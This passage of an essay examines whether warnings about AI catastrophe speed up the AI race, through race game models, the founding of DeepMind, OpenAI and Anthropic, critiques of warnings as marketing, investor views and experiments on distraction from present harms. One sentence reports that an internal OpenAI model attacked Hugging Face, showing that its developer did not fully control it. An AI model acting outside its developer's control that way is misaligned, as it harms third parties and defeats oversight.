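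Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. But they admit that a state might still build. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it doesn't. If it regards domination by the rival as no better than extinction, it will go ahead. If inspections brought the chance of the rival building one below 10%, the same state would hold back. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state can help create the threat it fears.

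Their case for cooperation therefore depends on verification, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. The case is also weak against people who race for market share, since they never accepted the premise of a decisive military advantage.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model is the starting point for much of this literature, suggests that rivals should not necessarily know more about each other, even if trust between them matters. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes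 a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

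| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

In this model, information is dangerous because a team that knows a rival is just behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between teams (up to a maximum of 1), so a leader that is only narrowly ahead takes almost no precautions. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Neither is ever safer than teams knowing no one's capability, including their own.

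Enmity and the number of teams also affect the risk. Halving enmity reduces the 42% to 23%. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster under total ignorance from 0% to 60%.

A public warning can easily make these conditions worse. Evidence that superintelligence is close often shows who is ahead, and talk of the winner dominating everyone else raises enmity. But in the model, a warning that convinced the teams that disaster was far worse than losing would make them take more care, just as lower enmity would. The model can't represent a warning that persuades everyone to stop, because in it somebody always builds the AI.

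The teams also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed, and danger begins when the more capable firm passes it. The firms can race, or they can "pace" the frontier by keeping level with the threshold.

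The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of the risk of racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. Permanent pacing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing only if it is at most (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria. In one example the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the hazard could rise from 0.5 to almost 1 and the firms might still race. A warning that raised the perceived hazard into this range would make permanent pacing possible but would not by itself bring it about. Greater returns to capability (a higher α) raise both cutoffs, so here too they work against the warning.

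Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, when the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff at every distance from safety, pacing lasts only if the delay before a rival learns of progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track a company's internal models. This seems to contradict the older result, but there each team chooses only once, so it can use a rival's position only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that keep choosing can watch a rival's conduct and punish cheating, which gives both of them a reason not to cheat.

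Transparency doesn't always help. An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), opens with statements Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei made in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. In its model, each firm fears that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. The race narrative's central claim is that a rival will never slow down. In this model, that means the rival is the crazy type, so a warning that repeats the claim undermines the trust a slowdown depends on.

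*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that when the same resources are split among more competing firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### What the models leave out

These models take beliefs about the danger and the prize as given, so one can represent a warning only by changing those inputs. Most also assume that everyone holds the same beliefs, although real warnings persuade only some people. Suppose that in the two-player game one developer accepts the higher estimate of danger and the other keeps its original beliefs. The first then holds while the second races. The danger may still fall because only one developer is racing, but that developer is the one that took the warning less seriously.

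The people within a country or company also have different payoffs. Grace points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. For that person, V could be enormous, even if D includes the death of everyone else. Roussel and colleagues note that elections give governments short-term reasons to act against a country's long-term interest.

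Many of the models also restrict what the players can do. Roussel and colleagues let players only race or pause, and suggest also letting them continue with more attention to safety. Abraham and colleagues mention that latecomers may benefit from the first developer's work, which would make racing less attractive, and that minor accidents could turn the public against AI and stall its development. Grace thinks people can sometimes leave the game by making verifiable commitments or by lobbying governments to change the rules. A warning that reached voters could therefore slow the race even if it made every developer more eager to win.

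Most of this work shows the direction of an effect but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive neglect of safety as a familiar mechanism and tries to quantify it. But none of these models measures how much warnings raise people's estimate of the prize compared with their estimate of the danger, which is what we would need to know to settle the argument about warnings.

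## Whether warnings led people to found and join AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders who said that advanced AI might destroy humanity. The companies' histories are the strongest evidence that warnings sped up AI, because they show particular people hearing a warning and then starting or funding a company. But people who worry about AI can also help a company in ways that have little to do with their warnings, such as by introducing its founders to a rich investor.

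### DeepMind and its first investors

In 2010 Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI, which few investors then took seriously. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that all three had some connection to Yudkowsky. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres traces Legg's connection further back. Legg had written on a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, and in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century".

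DeepMind met its first major investor through the same circle. Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, and Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million according to Metz and colleagues, though Torres gives $1.85 million.

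It is less clear that fear had much to do with this. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel invested partly because AI was an unfashionable bet, and quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast. His 2001 mailing list advertised discussion of "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", when AI begins to redesign itself and improves out of human control. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, but his enthusiasm could have inspired an early reader as easily as his warnings. Legg plainly took the warnings seriously and they didn't stop him, but that doesn't show that they led him to co-found DeepMind.

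Hassabis did once raise money with a warning, though a private one. In about 2012 Musk told him that a colony on Mars would let people escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He then boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. This may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind for $650 million, although Page had also seen DeepMind's system play Atari games.

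Because of their worries, the founders also insisted that the terms of the sale ban military use and create an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused these conditions. According to the review that describes the meeting with Thiel, the oversight plan failed completely, and DeepMind now has no such board and sells military technology to the government.

### OpenAI and the wish to beat Google

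Musk told a court in April 2026, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. In testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

Musk was not a neutral witness, because he was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the suit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The jury rejected the suit the following month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

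The dates also fit his story poorly. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, but Altman had already proposed a rival to Google by then. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages released mainly through the lawsuit, includes one that Altman sent Musk on 25 May. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up funder he then ran, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". By 24 June Altman had sent him a plan to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

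If the quarrel took place in July, it may have made Musk commit, but it can't have given Altman the idea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit Musk's account better.

Altman had read and been impressed by a published warning about AI months before he co-founded OpenAI. Earlier in 2015, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, also quotes him telling an audience that June that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" before it did.

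Still, the May email's argument for building AI depends on the beliefs that nobody can stop AI and that Google would be a bad owner of it, as well as on the warning. A reader of Bostrom who rejected either belief would have had no reason to start a laboratory.

Over the next two years the founders worried about who would own AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, later reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, but objected to a structure that would let Musk do so. By July 2017 the founders, who had set out to keep AGI from Google, were also thinking about China. In an exchange that month, which OpenAI (2024) published, Musk forwarded a news report of China's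 plan to lead the world in AI and warned, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI go from non-profit to company to "Government project".

The new laboratory also made AI researchers more expensive to hire. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's first recruits, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

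Readers of the released emails disagreed about how much Musk's fear mattered. One thought a clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented what followed. Another thought some other story would have served as well as the one about Page, because people like Musk want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Musk's record fits the second view fairly well. He tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it, tried to take control of OpenAI in 2017, and left when he failed. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause, and OpenAI dates the start of his AI company, xAI, to the same month.

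### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Amodei was already building advanced AI at OpenAI, where he led the work on GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. He thought a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft was making the laboratory too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers tried and failed to persuade the board to remove Altman, then left. In 2021 a group of about 15 started Anthropic, planning to build AI under much tighter controls. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century, put in $25 million and led the first funding round of $124 million.

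Warnings contributed more to Anthropic's founding than to DeepMind's, since they gave the founders much of their motive and led to some of the funding. But at first their main effect was to move skilled people from one laboratory to another. This added a competitor, but the number of people able to build advanced AI hardly changed until Anthropic began to hire.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought another AI company could reduce the danger. Under his theory of a "Race to the Top" on safety, a careful company can publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and its detailed risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry. Its good practices also attract the best recruits, so competitors have to copy them. He says the theory doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

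Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. As its head, he has an interest in reaching that conclusion. He also does not estimate how much the acceleration added to the risk, which one would need to know before concluding that Anthropic reduced the risk overall.

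The release of ChatGPT suggests that Anthropic could speed up the race considerably even when it held back its own product. According to the review that discusses Thiel's motives, Mallaby found that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product it had already built. Companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then. Once consumers took to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him five months later, "This is wartime".

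Amodei now wants laws to limit the pace of AI, and Anthropic has adopted some limits voluntarily. He still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### The charge that the people who warned built the industry

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", which *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* cites as evidence. Torres quotes more of the remark, lightly edited. In it, Altman said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

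Altman was running the leading AI company and Yudkowsky was among its fiercest critics, so it suited Altman to suggest that Yudkowsky had helped to start the race. Torres thinks the remark is basically right but agrees that Altman was partly trolling. Some parts of the remark are better supported than others. Metz and colleagues and Mallaby independently support the claim about DeepMind's funding. Altman has first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI, but in his 2015 post he gave the highest praise to Bostrom's book. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than "anyone else" is hard to believe when the other candidates include Hinton, whose students trained the image-recognition system that set off the commercial boom in 2012.

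Torres goes further than Altman and argues that, without the doomers, "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Torres points to how the companies were founded and to the communities around them. Yudkowsky's website LessWrong became a centre for discussion of AGI. Believers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, went to work at all the main laboratories. Tallinn co-founded the institute behind the pause letter and also invested early in DeepMind, though his fund ended up with only about 1% of it. Torres thinks these people expected someone to build AGI eventually and considered themselves the best qualified to do it. Torres compares asking them for solutions now to making a man captain after he drilled a hole in the boat.

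The histories show that people who feared AI started and funded the companies, but not that fear was decisive in each case or that no one else would have done the same. Torres's examples also come from people who went on to build AI. A history of AI companies leaves out people who read the same warnings and became safety researchers or stayed out of AI, so it can't show the average effect of a warning.

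In testimony published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that fears of extinction predate the AI companies by decades. This counters the claim that the companies invented the fear, but not Torres's argument, which requires the warnings to have come first. Krueger thinks company heads fear what they are building but continue because they believe "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and because they want to make a great deal of money. He thinks they are wrong to assume that nobody can stop the race, since governments could do so by controlling the supply of computer chips. If he is right, a warning that includes a believable way to stop the race is much less likely to lead someone to found another AI company.

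One reader of the Toxoplasma post compared the charge to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. The reader said you couldn't blame even Einstein's letter urging President Roosevelt to take up atomic research without first thinking through the alternatives.

### Whether the same models would have come anyway

Demand for AI researchers didn't depend on anyone's fear of extinction. In 2012, Hinton and two graduate students put themselves up for auction after showing how well their system recognised objects. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and Google won at $44 million, about 20 times what Thiel had put into DeepMind two years earlier. Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream, and if he was right, DeepMind needed an eccentric backer for only a couple of years.

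Cheaper computing was having the same effect. In July 2017 Sutskever told his colleagues that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and that "we needed modern hardware to get them working". He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 of the chips used for training, compared with OpenAI's 600. He was asking for a bigger budget at the time, and 17 months earlier he had told Musk that missing ideas mattered more than computing power. But if he was right in 2017, any rich company that kept buying chips would probably have found the right methods before long.

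Google was the obvious candidate to build advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. It later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had language models before ChatGPT but didn't make them central to its strategy, and DeepMind fell behind for a while because, in about 2019, it underestimated how much making models larger would improve them. Google released its chatbot Bard only after ChatGPT forced it to respond. Without that pressure, it would probably have built similar models, but it was in no hurry to sell them.

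The founding of OpenAI probably brought powerful chatbots forward by between several months and a few years. That range is a guess, though a gap of decades seems unlikely given Google's resources. The effect on the number of competitors seems larger and more certain. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, and OpenAI ended that hope. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, since much of the book describes Musk and Altman starting a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

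Even a single project might not have been slow or safe. Google answered to shareholders, and Page apparently didn't mind if machines replaced us. Someone who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful than the companies that would otherwise have led the field can accept most of Torres's history and still see the result as an improvement.

### Why people join and why they leave

A company needs many more employees than founders, so warnings could have more effect by attracting employees. Torres cites reporting in the *New York Times* that effective altruists "beat the drum so loudly" about AGI that many young people decided to work on it, and that many of Anthropic's early hires came from the movement. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down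 why, and reports that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Amodei is an employer describing his own company's appeal, and candidates have an obvious reason to praise the values of a company that has just hired them. But if his account is accurate, it counts partly against the idea that a reputation for safety speeds up AI. Candidates who turned down other AI companies to join Anthropic would presumably have worked for one of those companies otherwise. Anthropic's reputation changed where they worked, and perhaps how carefully the work was done. The recruits who add to the pace are those who would otherwise have stayed in universities or safety research, and Amodei doesn't say how many there were.

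People also leave AI companies over safety. Hinton quit Google over ethical concerns, which took a famous researcher out of the industry, but the group that left OpenAI with Amodei built a competitor.

Most of OpenAI's staff were not ready to put such concerns above the company when the two conflicted in November 2023. Board members tried to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. So many employees threatened to leave with him that the board, also under pressure from investors, let him return within five days. Some of those employees may have joined because of the danger, and they may have thought the board was wrong about Altman. But by then OpenAI's survival also mattered a great deal to them.

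## Whether warnings advertise AI and distract from its present harms

Many critics think that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract investors and customers, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also saying that it is powerful. Many of them also believe that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. This could speed up the race by making rules on copyright, privacy or data centres less likely, since such rules would make AI slower and more expensive to build.

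### From "criti-hype" to the sales pitch

In 2021 Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In criti-hype, a critic believes a seller's exaggerated claims about a technology and objects to what would happen if they were true. This gives the critic a dramatic subject and supports the seller's claim that the technology works.

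*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to systems that can't do what their sellers claim, such as "emotion AI", which supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners shifted the law's focus to harms these systems were actually causing.

The term suits a product that doesn't work. It suits warnings about superintelligence only if they exaggerate what AI will be able to do, which is the point in dispute. An accurate warning might also attract investors, but they would be acting on good information.

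After the extinction statement of May 2023, critics applied the argument to the industry's own warnings. An editorial in *Nature* that June argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said this talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in *Undark* the same year that "doomsaying is great marketing." He thought it would make businesses fear being left behind and governments fear losing to China.

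Calo believed most people who signed the statement were sincere. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) likewise warned that well-meaning academics could promote corporate interests without intending to. But *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) found sceptics who accused Musk of raising the alarm to win the race or increase sales.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several company heads called for a slowdown. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio, who studies media and culture, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argued that AI is so expensive that investors will profit only if people use it for almost everything, which they will do only if they think it is extremely good. Warnings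 help persuade them, he joked, because an AI that could end civilisation should be able to handle office correspondence.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thought it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believed. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the industry had promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seemed to believe the myth.

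Most of these writers claim that the warnings advertise AI, not that the speakers are lying. One can test a speaker's sincerity by looking at what they give up, and Coxon gave up his job. But that doesn't show how his warning affected its audience, and giving up his job may even have made the warning a more convincing advertisement.

Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, suggested that companies may be showing off their models' abilities without meaning to, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. She thought investors might value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane doubted that recent incidents were publicity. An internal OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and he thought this suggested that OpenAI did not fully control its system. Both views appear in 凤凰网's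 *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of the TechCrunch discussion.

### Two models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and said it would not release the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The announcement drew publicity, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking it.

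In July of that year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But an impressive language model is a good reason to invest in the company that built it, whether or not the company withholds it. The order of events therefore can't show how much the warning contributed to the investment. Measuring that would require a comparison with a similar model that a similar company released without a warning.

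Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, it gave access only to selected organisations. They were to use the model to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic some sales at first, but every organisation outside the programme also learned from it that others had a powerful tool for defending themselves. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Sincere worry could explain this behaviour, as could a wish to build demand.

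Both cases involved misuse by other people, and warnings about misuse are much easier to turn into sales than warnings about extinction. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers can buy AI to defend itself, but no product would protect it from a superintelligence that nobody controls. A warning that a company's own models may disobey could put customers off altogether. The advertising argument is more convincing for warnings about hacking than for warnings of catastrophe.

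### What investors said and did

For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked investors and analysts about the September warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating firm S&P, said investors weren't asking whether a company would end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were more interested in how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

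Singh also thought that existential risk, if anything, helped the companies. He argued that if AI is that dangerous, governments and businesses will have to buy it to defend themselves, when they could otherwise choose not to. He said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", a company's tour to pitch to investors before its initial public offering (IPO) of shares.

Paul Kedrosky said some other investors feared that the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

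These interviews show that some professionals find the advertising argument plausible, but not that anyone bought shares because of a warning. Singh's first answer suggests that fast growth was already enough to interest investors.

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering. This was three months before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have prompted the offering. In October it published its prospectus, which tells investors about the business and its risks. The prospectus says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards.

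*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing. The filing warns, for example, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400, so a company can list many risks without believing that its technology could cause human extinction.

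The law also requires a company to tell investors about its risks. Anthropic could hardly omit a danger that its chief executive puts at 10% to 25%, so the sentence is weak evidence of a sales strategy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If extinction were a good selling point, the prospectus would probably make more of it. Lawyers may partly explain the caution, but they would hardly have needed Anthropic to make the danger sound smaller.

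Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that helps to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, accused the company's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while telling investors that it was their "competitive advantage". If the accusation is fair, Anthropic could promote the power of its technology to investors directly and did not need to imply it by talking about danger.

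Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 19 November at $83 each, and they closed the first day 17% higher, at $97.17. The warnings in its prospectus didn't frighten off enough buyers to spoil the sale. But the price doesn't show whether the warnings attracted buyers, who also knew that Anthropic had taken in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. According to Direct Message News, the shares opened at $111.50, so they fell about 13% by the close. The warnings didn't change during the day, so other things must have moved the price.

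A better test would compare changes in the share prices of AI companies and similar companies in the hours after an unexpected warning. Anthropic had no public share price in September, so nobody can use this test to measure how Coxon's resignation affected it. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the slowdown calls. If warnings worked as advertising, those stocks should have risen, but share prices fall for many reasons.

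Caution can also cost a company money. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then designated it a national security risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic has a legal duty to balance their interests against humanity's. A company that only talks about danger, without acting on it, may avoid these costs, but talk can hurt it too. After Coxon resigned, David Sacks said the offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

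### People with nothing to sell

Many of the people who warn about AI don't work for AI companies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI would be foolish. They also mention the late Pope, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15%.

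Outsiders can have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and charities that work on the danger need donors, but these interests don't depend on AI companies making money. An outsider's warning can still advertise AI, because investors can read it as easily as an executive's.

Defenders of the warnings also point out that other industries, such as airlines, don't advertise that they may kill their customers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because arms makers do sell the power to kill, though for use against the customer's enemies. Several large AI companies have raised or spent fortunes without mentioning extinction. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and in 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expressed only enthusiasm about AI when he wrote to shareholders.

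Company heads who warn of AI catastrophe don't do so at every opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but didn't mention the threat to human existence that he had written about in 2015. This omission would be strange if he thought extinction was his best advertisement. He may have worried more about regulation than about sales that day. If so, he expected talk of catastrophe to hurt his company in front of lawmakers.

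The philosopher Huw Price objected to *Nature*'s editorial for a different reason. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he thinks a danger to the whole species should have to be rarer still before anyone dismisses it. *Nature* had compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Price replied that good safety procedures filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings as noise, unless those attacks bear on whether the advice is credible.

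Price is right that a bad motive doesn't make a warning false. If it did, one would also have to distrust people in the industry who say the danger is small. But a true warning from an honest person can still raise money for the wrong company.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, offered an explanation in 2023 of how warnings about extinction could distract from AI's present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take their cues from one another about what deserves attention. Time spent on extinction therefore can't be spent on surveillance or jobs.

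They also expected laws against a rogue superintelligence to be a poor fit for other problems. For example, a ban on publishing AI models openly might make a dangerous system harder to build, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that the total amount of attention may not be fixed. A warning about extinction can persuade people that the effects of AI in general deserve more thought, and some of their interest may extend to bias or privacy. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mainly with AI safety, treats it as an empirical question whether warnings bring more attention to these present harms than they take away.

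*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction weakens regulation. It argues that technology executives dominate policy debates because they were already rich and powerful, and that companies in most markets prefer to regulate themselves. A wider range of dangers also strengthens the case for regulating now.

The largest direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

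One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

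Compared with the control group, people who read the existential headlines changed their ratings by these amounts:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
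| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them care less about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found no fall. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read.

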